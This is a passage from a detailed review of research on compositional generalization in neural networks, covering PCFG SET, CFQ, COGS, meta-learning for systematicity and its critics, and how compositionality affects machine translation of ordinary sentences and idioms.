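The same network also receives the whole expression at once. If it again outputs C A B B, the two answers are consistent. They would also be consistent if both contained the same error. Expressions in the test took five steps on average.

None of the networks did well. The convolutional network was the most consistent, at 0.59, followed by the transformer at 0.54 and the recurrent network at 0.46. The researchers had expected the convolutional network to do best because it builds its representations from short stretches of neighboring words.

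The transformer solved about 92% of complete expressions, but its answer matched the one it reached step by step on only 54%. For at least 38% of the expressions, then, it must have solved the whole correctly but made a mistake when working through the steps, even though each step contained only one operation, which should have made the problem easier.

The researchers examined 300 of the failures by hand, 100 per type of network. The most common problem was an operation applied to a string of more than five symbols, the maximum length in training. For example, "reverse echo A B C D E" and "reverse A B C D E E" have the same answer, E E D C B A. A network might solve the first and fail on the second, so the difficulty could not be in writing the answer. If the network had solved the first by applying "echo" and then "reverse", it should have been able to reverse the six symbols in the second.

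Hupkes and colleagues inferred that the networks fused operations. A network would learn "reverse echo" as a single operation and apply it directly to A B C D E, without computing the intermediate string. It might solve "repeat copy swap echo X" with two double operations instead of four single ones. This would also explain the systematicity results. Fusing works on the ordinary test set, because the training data contain plenty of examples of every pair, but it fails when a pair is missing from training.

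The 2019 version also offered another explanation for the systematicity results. Removing the four pairs left slightly fewer examples of the operations in those pairs, so the networks may have learned those operations less well. The localism errors support the fusing explanation, but both causes could have contributed.

Fusing operations is sometimes acceptable. A person who understands addition may still skip it in 5 + 3 − 3 after noticing that the threes cancel. Hupkes and colleagues argued that a network that fuses operations should also keep a separate representation of each one, because it may need them in other combinations.

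They then tested whether the networks had learned general operations by applying each operation on its own to longer and longer strings. All three networks were nearly perfect up to five symbols. The recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols in every run. The transformer solved some strings of up to nine symbols, and the convolutional network solved some of up to 12 or 13, although it almost always failed the "reverse" operation on strings of six.

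A learner with a general idea of reversing should be able to reverse six symbols after learning to reverse five. The recurrent network's sudden failure suggests that it had learned a separate procedure for each string length. The researchers thought the other two networks' more gradual decline could reflect practical limits on applying a general rule. Lengthening the string that "remove_first" or "remove_second" deletes did not hurt any network's performance, which suggests that the difficulty was in handling long strings that had to appear in the output.

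This finding makes the localism score harder to interpret. Unrolling often produces strings of more than five symbols, and the networks had never received such strings directly. A low score may therefore reflect unfamiliar inputs as well as a failure to compute the parts first. A version of the test in which no intermediate string exceeded five symbols would separate these two causes.

The case for fusing is also indirect, because it rests on the networks' outputs and not on how they computed them. Vegner and colleagues make a more general version of this criticism, which is that the 1988 argument was about representations, but most later tests measured only behavior, which can be systematic or unsystematic for other reasons. They want researchers to examine the inner workings of networks as well.

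In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer on PCFG SET and searched it for a circuit for each of the ten operations. A circuit here is a small set of internal activations that reproduces the network's behavior on an operation when they replace all other activations with their average values. They found a circuit for every operation. The one for "copy" was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, which makes sense because most operations involve some copying.

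Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", but together they got 78% of "echo" examples right. Other combinations worked less well. Merging the "swap" and "reverse" circuits gave only 33% accuracy on "shift" and lowered accuracy on "reverse" to 45%, from 96% for the "reverse" circuit alone.

These results suggest that a transformer can have partly separate and partly shared circuits for individual operations, which counts against the view that it learns only fused combinations. But Mondorf and colleagues looked for circuits for single operations, not for pairs, so their network could also have used shortcuts for common pairs.

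### Overgeneralization

Children learning English sometimes say "goed" or "breaked". They are very unlikely to have copied these forms from adults, so many linguists take them as evidence that the child has learned a rule and is applying it too widely. Connectionists and their critics had a well-known dispute about the past tense in the 1980s and 1990s. Hupkes and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in neural networks during training.

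Since PCFG SET has no exceptions, they created some by giving four pairs of operations a different meaning.

| Input | Answer under the rule | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| reverse echo A B C | C C B A | A B C C |
| prepend remove_first A , B , C | C B | A B |
| echo remove_first A , B C | B C C | A B C |
| prepend reverse A B , C | C B A | A B B |

The training data contained no regular examples of these pairs, so a network could produce the answer in the middle column only by applying what it had learned about each operation elsewhere. The data contradicted that answer every time a pair appeared. In the main experiment, the number of exceptions for a pair was 0.1% of the number of times its rarer operation occurred.

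At regular points in training, the researchers sorted the networks' answers to the exceptions into three groups. For "reverse echo A B C", C C B A counted as overgeneralization, A B C C as memorization, and any other output as neither. The score in the main table is peak overgeneralization, the largest share of exceptions that a network answered by the rule at any of these points.

All three networks had high peaks, from 0.68 for the recurrent network to 0.88 for the transformer. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a clear sign that the networks had learned the underlying rules by then. After the peak, the transformer and the convolutional network gradually replaced the rule-based answers with the memorized ones and rarely gave any other answer. The recurrent network also stopped following the rule, but often without learning the exception, so many of its answers fell into the third group.

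The researchers repeated the experiment with rarer and more frequent exceptions:

- **At 0.01%**, the transformer and the recurrent network continued to apply the rule even after training had converged. Only the convolutional network memorized some of the exceptions.
- **At 0.05% and 0.1%**, all three networks overgeneralized early in training, and the transformer and convolutional network later switched to the exceptions.
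- **At 0.5%**, the networks hardly overgeneralized at all. Even the recurrent network could learn the exceptions, so its trouble at lower frequencies came from having too few examples.

Small differences in the data thus strongly affected whether these networks followed a rule or memorized. A higher peak is also not necessarily better, since a good learner of English needs both the regular "walked" and the irregular "went".

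The peaks provide some further evidence about systematicity, because the networks had never seen the four pairs with their regular meaning. At its peak, the transformer gave the regular answer to 88% of the exceptions, compared with 72% accuracy on the pairs withheld in the systematicity test. The two figures come from different pairs, and the peak is by definition the most favorable moment in training. Even so, the transformer could often combine operations correctly without having seen a correct example of the pair.

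### Limits and later use

Hupkes and colleagues presented their scores as an illustration of the tests and warned against treating them as general claims about recurrent networks, convolutional networks or transformers. They did only three runs per network and had not searched for the best hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as size and learning rate. A deeper recurrent network, a transformer with more attention heads or a convolutional network with wider filters might have behaved differently.

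Their caution proved justified when Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised transformers' accuracy from 72% to 96% on systematicity and from 50% to 85% on productivity, mainly by configuring the models differently. The original scores are therefore weak evidence of what transformers in general can learn, but they do show that a network can score 92% on a random split of a fully compositional language and still fail on many new combinations.

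The tests can be adapted to quite different models. Duneau restated them mathematically and used four of them to compare models built from quantum circuits with neural networks on simple questions about short stories. Duneau omitted the localism test because both kinds of model combined meanings locally by design. The two kinds scored within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity but differed by at least 10% on systematicity, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

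PCFG SET also doesn't show how much each property matters for natural language, where nobody knows exactly which compositional skills a task requires. *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) addresses this question by rebuilding the tests of systematicity, substitutivity and overgeneralization for English-Dutch translation.

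## Attempts to make networks pass the artificial tests, 2019 to 2023

Standard networks may have scored low on SCAN and PCFG SET either because they could not learn compositional rules or because experimenters had trained them in ways that did little to favor such rules. Between 2019 and 2023, some researchers built harder tests, while others changed the networks, the data or the training procedure to see which failures would go away.

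### CFQ and compound divergence

SCAN's designers had used intuition to choose which commands to hold back from training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to calculate how far the combinations in a test set differ from those in a training set. They call the building blocks of an example atoms, and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose a system has learned from the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A good test question would be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because all its atoms are familiar and only the compound is new.

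The calculation compares two frequency distributions, P for the training set and Q for the test set. If item k has the share pₖ in training and qₖ in the test, the Chernoff coefficient is

C(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

and the divergence is 1 − C. It equals 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, which makes it much more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

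For example, suppose one compound makes up 90% of the test set and another makes up the other 10%. If the training set contains the same two compounds in the opposite proportions, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the training set lacks the first compound, the divergence is 0.87.

An algorithm then sorts examples into the two sets, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making the compound divergence as large as possible. Keysers and colleagues call the result a maximum compound divergence split. They applied the method to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 computer-generated English questions, many about films. The network has to translate each question into a database query. These splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length and 0 for a random split.

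| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 1.1% |
| Universal transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 1.2% |

The universal transformer uses the same weights in every layer. All three networks trained on about 96,000 CFQ questions, and they scored above 95% on random splits with a tenth as many, so a general shortage of data does not explain the failures. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Differences in length between training and test examples predicted accuracy much less well. The networks' most common mistake was leaving something out. For example, the most accurate one left out the word "female" when given a question about a female Spanish film producer.

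### COGS

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) objected that a split chosen this way need not match any distinction a linguist would recognize. Their benchmark tests 21 specific kinds of combination that never occur in training. The network translates English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and is the one smiling in event x₂.

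Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that the network has seen the word and the structure before, but never that word in that structure. The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence structure is new.

| Type of gap | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: subject becomes object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Lexical: active becomes passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
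| Structural: modified object becomes modified subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Structural: deeper nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

On ordinary test sentences, the networks scored between 96% and 99%. On the new combinations, a transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks 32% and 16%, with large differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. Nearly all the correct answers were on lexical cases, and the networks scored at or close to zero on the structural ones. Kim and Linzen trained the networks on nesting at most 2 levels deep and tested them on 3 to 12 levels. People can follow 3 to 5 levels of such nesting, but the networks failed even at those depths. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Showing the network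 100 examples of each withheld word instead of one improved scores only on the lexical cases.

Later work questioned both the successes and the failures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates, so success on them would be weak evidence of composition. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details in the notation of the formulas strongly affect the scores, so some of the failures may come from the notation rather than from difficulty with the meaning of the sentences.

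### Changing the training settings

Csordás and colleagues thought earlier experimenters had underestimated transformers by taking their settings from machine translation without adjusting them. They began with the common rule of ending training when performance on a validation set stops improving. The COGS validation set contains the same kinds of sentence as the training set, so any reasonable network soon gets nearly all of them right. The rule therefore ended training while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Removing it, with no other change, raised the transformer's score from 35% to 65%.

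Csordás and colleagues also changed the scale of the embeddings. A transformer processes all words at once, so their order is usually marked by adding a list of numbers for each word's position to the list for the word itself. To balance the two, the original transformer multiplies the word's numbers by √d, where d is the length of the list. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position's numbers by √d and changed how they set the initial values of the word embeddings. After equally long training, average accuracy on PCFG SET productivity was 65% with the new method and 47% with the old one, whose results varied widely between runs. On COGS, the new method reached 80% and the old one 78%, but leaving both lists unscaled gave only 62%.

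They also tried encoding the distance between words in place of their absolute positions. A network that relies on absolute positions can learn from its training data that outputs always end by a certain point. On SCAN, with training outputs of up to 26 actions, this change raised a universal transformer's accuracy on longer outputs from 21% to 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, the modified network reached only 20%. The lower limit removes some combinations of rules from training, and 80% of the test items need those combinations.

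Reusing weights across layers helped on PCFG SET. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a network may have to learn the same operation several times to use it at different points in a sequence. The table compares earlier published scores with those of Csordás and colleagues, whose standard transformer already includes the longer training and better scaling.

| Test | Earlier score | Standard transformer | Best variant |
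|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET productivity | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| PCFG SET systematicity | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 20% | 20% |

Much of the original failure on PCFG SET and COGS thus came from the training settings, but scores on CFQ hardly changed. The COGS score is also consistent with a large remaining weakness, because all 21 gaps count equally and a network that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%.

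Ordinary validation scores were almost the same for good and bad configurations, so Csordás and colleagues had to look at performance on the new combinations to see which changes to the settings mattered. Keysers and colleagues had warned that tuning on the test distribution shows whether someone can make an architecture generalize in one known way, not whether a trained model will cope with a change that nobody anticipated.

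### Specialized architectures and extra data

Other researchers built the desired behavior into the network. One design guarantees that swapping two verbs in a command swaps the corresponding actions in the output, and Kim and Linzen note that it solved SCAN's tests of new words. Some networks with symbolic components got every SCAN command right. However, Csordás and colleagues questioned how flexible such solutions were, because methods inspired by SCAN had brought only limited gains on other datasets. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested a network with a built-in parser. The network did well on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions written by people, but scored 2.8% on the new combinations in COGS.

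Data augmentation adds training examples without changing the network, often by recombining pieces of existing examples. For instance, a program can produce "the dog ate" from "the cat slept", "the dog slept" and "the cat ate". This can work well, but the program, rather than the network, determines which parts are interchangeable. If the program produces the withheld combinations, the test no longer measures whether the network could have handled them without seeing them in training.

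### Meta-learning for compositionality

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer and changed its training tasks. They used a form of meta-learning, which trains a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. They wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

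Each learning problem, or episode, uses a small artificial language with its own randomly generated grammar. Four words stand for colored circles and three others are functions that rearrange or repeat circles. In the language for the main test,

- "dax" is a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one;
- "fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red;
- "blicket" puts one circle between two copies of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green;
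- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

A fourth color word, "zup", appears in the study examples only by itself, as "jump" does in SCAN. The queries then combine it with the functions.

The network receives 14 study examples and a query as one long input and has to produce the right circles. Because "dax" may mean something else in the next episode, the network can succeed across episodes only by extracting the meanings from the study examples. After training the network on 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on the language above, whose grammar they had kept out of training.

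They gave the same task to 25 people, who practiced the study examples with feedback and could see them while answering.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers needing longer outputs than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

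The similarity comes partly from the training, in which Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When the researchers took only each network's most likely answers, the most systematic of ten trained networks got everything right.

The researchers also compared how well different models predicted people's individual answers. On the first task, the network did no better than a symbolic program that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes as people. In a second task, people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without seeing any examples. The network did much better on this task, for which it had trained on other participants' guesses.

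Lake and Baroni made new training episodes for SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words. The table gives the same transformer's error rate with and without training on these episodes.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |

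The meta-trained network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases in COGS. Shuffling words gives a network practice with new words but not with new sentence structures or longer outputs. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its query differs from its study examples, but that it does not let a standard network generalize to unfamiliar kinds of episodes.

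### Whether the training supplies the answer

Critics focused on this limit. If a network can compose only after 100,000 training episodes in composing the same kinds of expression, the training may have supplied the bias that the test was meant to detect. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the training and the test use the same task and the same class of grammars, and suggest that "pretraining" would be a better name for the method. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that if the choice of words and colors is ignored, the grammars in 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a combination of function rules that already occurred in training.

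Both groups also found mistakes that a systematic learner should not make. Goodale and Mascarenhas used a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 new queries in the language of the human experiment and tested each with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 right under every assignment and 25 under none. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when the color it had seen only in isolation was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of color should make no difference.

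The network was equally inconsistent at learning words for repetition. All the function rules in its training produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, and it could not reliably learn "repeat four times" either. They did not give these tests to people, but it would be very surprising if an adult who understood "three times" and "five times" had trouble with "four times".

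Woydt and colleagues found episodes in which the network answered only about half of the queries correctly. In the worst episode, it answered 41% correctly and kept confusing a word for "twice" with one for "thrice". The researchers seem to have used the version that had also learned to imitate human errors, which would account for some of the mistakes.

*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) suggests why practice on compositional problems may not be enough. It reports that networks trained on tasks with simple underlying rules tended to learn the statistical patterns those rules produced rather than the rules themselves. The networks could still score well on new tasks of the same kind.

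Defenders of meta-learning reply that the objection confuses two kinds of learning. The network slowly adjusts its weights over many episodes, and within a single episode it works out an unfamiliar language from a few examples. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that the first kind of learning can produce the second and bias it toward composition. The second kind does generalize beyond its own data, the study examples. On this view, a bias that comes from training is not a problem, because human compositionality may have the same origin. *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into predictions about the brain and child development. Lake and Baroni likewise note that children's ability to combine functions improves between infancy and preschool, though they concede that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

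The reply refutes the claim that a learned bias cannot be a real one, but it does less to explain why minds are reliably systematic, which was the challenge posed in 1988. To meet that challenge, its defenders would have to show that ordinary childhood experience provides suitable practice and that the resulting ability extends well beyond what was practiced. The errors with repetition suggest that Lake and Baroni's network had not acquired such a general ability.

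### What a failure can show about an architecture

A low score on one of these tests shows that a network with a particular architecture, training data and settings did not learn the intended rule. It cannot show that the architecture is incapable of following the rule, and one success with the same architecture refutes that claim. For example, the transformer that failed on 99% of SCAN's "jump" commands after ordinary training solved nearly all of them after meta-learning.

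Failures that persist through many changes in training are better evidence of a limit, but they can also mislead. None of the changes that Csordás and colleagues made to transformers had much effect on CFQ. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, later trained two transformer language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the same splits. The models had already learned from large amounts of text, and they scored 79% and 81%. Rewarding them for correct final answers added two or three points. These scores show that 20% is not a ceiling for transformers, but they don't measure how much composing the models did, because CFQ had been public since 2019 and the models may have seen similar queries or the benchmark itself.

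SCAN's length split has been harder to solve. The same two models scored 12% and 18% on it, and at best 23% after the additional training. These low scores are not clear evidence against the architecture, because a universal transformer handled longer outputs perfectly once its training data contained more of the necessary combinations. Showing that the architecture itself is limited would take a mathematical proof, or failures across a wide range of data and settings together with an explanation of their cause.

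The same caution applies to successes. A network's ability to compose after special training is little evidence about networks that did not have that training, so anyone relying on a trained network needs to know what that network itself learned.

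## From artificial languages to natural language, 2021 to 2023

Results on SCAN or PCFG SET may not apply to the networks that people rely on, which learn from ordinary text. In these two artificial languages, a word has the same effect wherever it occurs, and every input has one right answer. English words change meaning with context, and most sentences have several good translations. A network could therefore compose perfectly on PCFG SET and still do badly on English because it ignored context. It could also fail on SCAN but translate well, because large collections of text contain so many of the combinations it needs. By 2021 the second possibility looked likely, since the kinds of network that failed on SCAN's "jump" commands were very successful at translation.

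### Gains on SCAN and gains in translation

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, changed the transformer so that it did better on SCAN and then checked whether it also translated better. They took their ideas from convolutional networks, which had scored much higher on "jump". Every layer of each modified network had a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much attention contributes. They combined the gate with one of three changes to the attention between words of the same sentence. They replaced this attention with convolutions, limited it to words within a fixed distance, or let the network learn how much to favor words at each distance.

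The German and Nepali columns in the table use BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matches a human translation.

| Network | SCAN "jump" | German to English | English to Nepali | French adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 | 4.43 | 64% |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7% | 33.44 | 4.63 | 67% |
| Gate and fixed distance | 33.6% | 34.32 | 4.12 | 68% |
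| Gate and learned distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | 5.01 | 73% |

The last column comes from a test modeled on "jump". Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it. The researchers filtered a collection of parliamentary translations so that each of eight nouns appeared in training with only one adjective. "Response", for example, appeared only with "specific", which follows its noun in French. The test included "new response", where the adjective comes first in French. The score is the share of 659 translations that contained both the right noun and the right adjective. The standard transformer sometimes kept the familiar order by using a different adjective, translating "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution".

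The network that did best on SCAN translated no better than the standard one when German training data was plentiful. It did better than the standard network on the French adjectives and in translating between English and Nepali or Sinhala, for which there is little training data. Chaabouni and colleagues report the largest of these translation gains as 13.1%, but that is about half a BLEU point on a very low score. The network with a fixed attention distance was ten times as accurate as the standard one on "jump" but translated worse in all four directions with little data. A higher SCAN score thus did not reliably predict better translation, even among closely related networks.

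### How compositional a translation should be

*The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* starts from the more basic problem that good translation requires both local and global processing. In local processing, the translation of "the girl" should stay the same whatever she does, and changing one half of a sentence joined by "and" should not affect the translation of the other half. This lets a translator reuse what they have learned. But in "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the word "bananas" helps to show that "dates" means fruit and not appointments. The idiom "raining cats and dogs" also needs global processing, because a word-for-word Dutch translation would be nonsense. A translator cannot just store every idiom as a unit either, because "kicked the bucket" is literal when a child kicks a bucket off the pavement.

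Dankers and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of processing. They trained transformers to translate from English to Dutch on about 1 million, 8.6 million or 69 million sentence pairs, with five networks for each amount. Unlike SCAN's designers, they did not remove any combinations from the training data. They changed an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the translation, then checked whether it had only that effect. A sentence can have many correct translations, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy, as in the Amsterdam group's earlier tests of synonyms and localism.

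The test sentences were of three kinds. Synthetic sentences, such as "The poet criticises the king," came from simple templates. Semi-natural sentences combined templates with longer phrases from real text, and natural sentences came directly from the training data.

For systematicity, the researchers made two kinds of change:

- **Within a sentence.** They replaced one noun with another. The translations counted as consistent if they differed in only one word, apart from any necessary change between the Dutch articles "de" and "het".
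- **Across "and".** They joined two sentences, then either changed a noun in the first or replaced the first sentence completely. The translation of the second sentence was supposed to stay the same.

For substitutivity, they used 20 pairs of British and American synonyms, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant" or "doughnut" and "donut". They compared the full translations and, separately, those of the synonyms alone. The table gives some of the average consistency scores.

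| Change and type of sentence | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun, synthetic | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Subject noun, semi-natural | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Noun before "and", natural second sentence | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Whole sentence before "and", synthetic second sentence | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Whole sentence before "and", natural second sentence | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
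| Synonym, natural, full translation | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Synonym, natural, synonym only | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The networks' translation of one part of a sentence often depended too much on the rest. Even with all the training data, replacing the sentence before "and" changed the translation of a natural sentence after it more than half the time. When a word was replaced with a synonym, much of the inconsistency between the two translations was in other parts of the sentence. In one case the synonym itself was mistranslated. A network translated "doughnut" correctly but sometimes translated "donut" as "ezel", the Dutch word for donkey.

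More data made the networks more local on most of these measures, but it hardly changed their consistency when the researchers replaced the subject of a semi-natural sentence. Dankers and colleagues considered the trend unfavorable because composition is supposed to let a learner manage with few examples, and these networks needed many before they translated more compositionally.

### Idioms and the opposite mistake

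The third test used 20 English idioms whose proper Dutch translation differs from the literal one. The researchers looked for words that suggested a translation was too literal. For example, a good translation of "by heart" is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head", so a translation containing "hart" was probably too literal. They checked the networks at ten points during training.

At first, the networks produced only common Dutch words that had little to do with the input. They then translated idioms literally, and later began to learn the idiomatic translations. At the peak of the literal phase, they translated "out of the blue" literally in more than 90% of natural sentences. The Amsterdam group had found similar overgeneralization with PCFG SET, but here the exceptions were real idioms.

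The networks also translated idioms literally more often in synthetic and semi-natural sentences than in natural ones. When the researchers placed each idiom among ten random words, the networks translated nearly all of them literally, including ones they usually handled well. They had apparently learned to use the idiomatic meaning only in certain contexts.

By the end of training, networks with more data translated fewer idioms literally. More data made the networks process ordinary sentences more locally and idioms less locally, and both changes are improvements. The networks' main weakness was judging whether a phrase needed local processing.

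Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, found the same weakness with far more idioms. They tested existing systems that translate English into seven European languages on about 37,000 sentences containing expressions that can be idioms. The systems translated between 76% and 82% of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language. When a system paraphrased an idiom instead, its encoder showed more attention among the idiom's words and less between them and the rest of the sentence, which suggests that it was treating the phrase more like a single unit. The researchers warned that training systems to be more compositional could make idiom translation worse, and recommended checking for this.

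Large language models have since reduced the problem. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) found that two GPT models translated out of English less literally than dedicated translation systems, especially when a sentence contained an idiom. For "He survived by the skin of his teeth", a dedicated system produced a French sentence about the skin of his teeth, while GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse" (he only just survived). *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of nine systems, GPT-4, still made mistakes in 28% of cases.

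Some newer models have the opposite problem and read literal phrases as idioms. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the meaning of a phrase in context from four options. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right 97.0% of the time when the phrase was figurative but only 35.2% of the time when it was literal. The question asked what the phrase "means", which may have encouraged the model to give the idiom's dictionary meaning, so the result does not show that it would make the same mistake when translating.

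Automatic scoring can hide overly literal translations. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested 21 systems that rate a translation without comparing it to a human one. Most scored literal translations of idioms higher than idiomatic translations.

### Which inconsistencies were errors

A change in translation is not necessarily a mistake. To find out how many were, Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs from the systematicity test and another 900 from the synonym test. They sorted the changes in the systematicity pairs into four groups:

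- **Errors (40%).** One translation contained a mistake that the other did not. For example, a network translated "poets" correctly in one sentence and as "de potten" ("the pots") in the other.
- **Rephrasing (38%).** Both versions were equally good or equally bad, as when "athlete" became "atleet" in one and "sporter" in the other.
- **Ambiguity (16%).** The network switched between two possible readings of the English, such as a company director and a film director.
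- **Formatting (6%).** Most of these changes were in punctuation.

The proportion of errors fell from 59% for the networks with the least training data to 34% for the middle group and 27% for those with the most. Consistency scores alone therefore understate how much the networks improved. Across the "and" tests that supplied these pairs, the translation changed about 48% of the time with the least data and 30% with the most. Multiplying these rates by the proportion of errors suggests that harmful changes fell from roughly 28% of cases to roughly 8%.

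In the synonym test, only 24% of the changes involved the synonym. The researchers looked for good reasons for the other changes, such as a British spelling prompting a more formal style in Dutch, but found none. They argued that even harmless rephrasing can be a concern if users need predictable translations, because small differences in wording can alter the meaning. For example, a network translated "the single largest business establishment" sometimes as "the largest" and sometimes as "the only largest".

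### Splitting real text automatically

The paradox study required templates, lists of synonyms and idioms, and people who knew both languages well. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) wanted a test that a program could build from any collection of translations. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* adapts the method behind CFQ, which keeps the parts equally common in the training and test sets but makes their combinations differ.

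They applied it to Europarl, a collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament. A parser identified the grammatical relations in 300,000 English sentences. The atoms were the dictionary forms of words and the types of relation between them. A compound was two words and the relation that joined them, such as "workable" modifying "solution". A program then assigned sentences to the training or test set one at a time, each time choosing the option that brought the divergences closest to their targets.

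The researchers made splits with a compound divergence of 0.1, where most combinations are familiar, and of 1.0, where none of the combinations they tracked occurs in both the training and test sets. Atom divergence was 0.01 or less in both cases. They trained a transformer on about 200,000 sentences from each split and scored it with chrF2++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human one. Their generalization score was the result on the harder split divided by the result on the easier one.

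| Target language | Divergence 0.1 | Divergence 1.0 | Generalization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.23 | 50.12 | 0.92 |
| French | 60.11 | 57.13 | 0.95 |
| Greek | 57.05 | 53.77 | 0.94 |
| Finnish | 50.48 | 48.30 | 0.96 |

The losses of about 4% to 8% were small but consistent. The new combinations probably caused them, because the networks also did worse on these splits than on random ones, even though random splits differ more in their individual words. Sentence length was nearly the same in the easy and hard splits, so it does not explain the difference.

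These losses cannot be compared directly with the much larger ones on CFQ, because CFQ counts an answer as wrong if any part of it is wrong, while chrF2++ still gives credit for the rest of a sentence when a network mistranslates one phrase. The Europarl test sentences also contained many familiar combinations. To keep the calculation manageable, Moisio and colleagues had ignored the 200 most common words and all words that occurred fewer than ten times. They acknowledged that they had not conclusively shown that their test measures compositional generalization.

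The same team had already used the method on parts of words. *Evaluating Morphological Generalisation in Machine Translation by Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) reports that small vocabularies help translation systems handle new word forms. This may be because a system with a small vocabulary has to build more words out of pieces.

### Whether different tests agree

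By 2023 researchers could choose from many tests of compositional generalization, both artificial and natural. If these tests measured the same ability, they should have ranked networks in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this with six models:

- T5 and BART, two transformers that had already learned from large amounts of text.
- A transformer and two recurrent networks without such pretraining. One of the recurrent networks read its input in both directions.
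- Neural-BTG, the network with a built-in parser that had failed on COGS.

They compared these models on 18 splits of four datasets: the artificial SCAN and COGS, and GeoQuery and Spider, which contain database questions written by people. The splits included random splits, splits by length and several kinds that withheld combinations from training.

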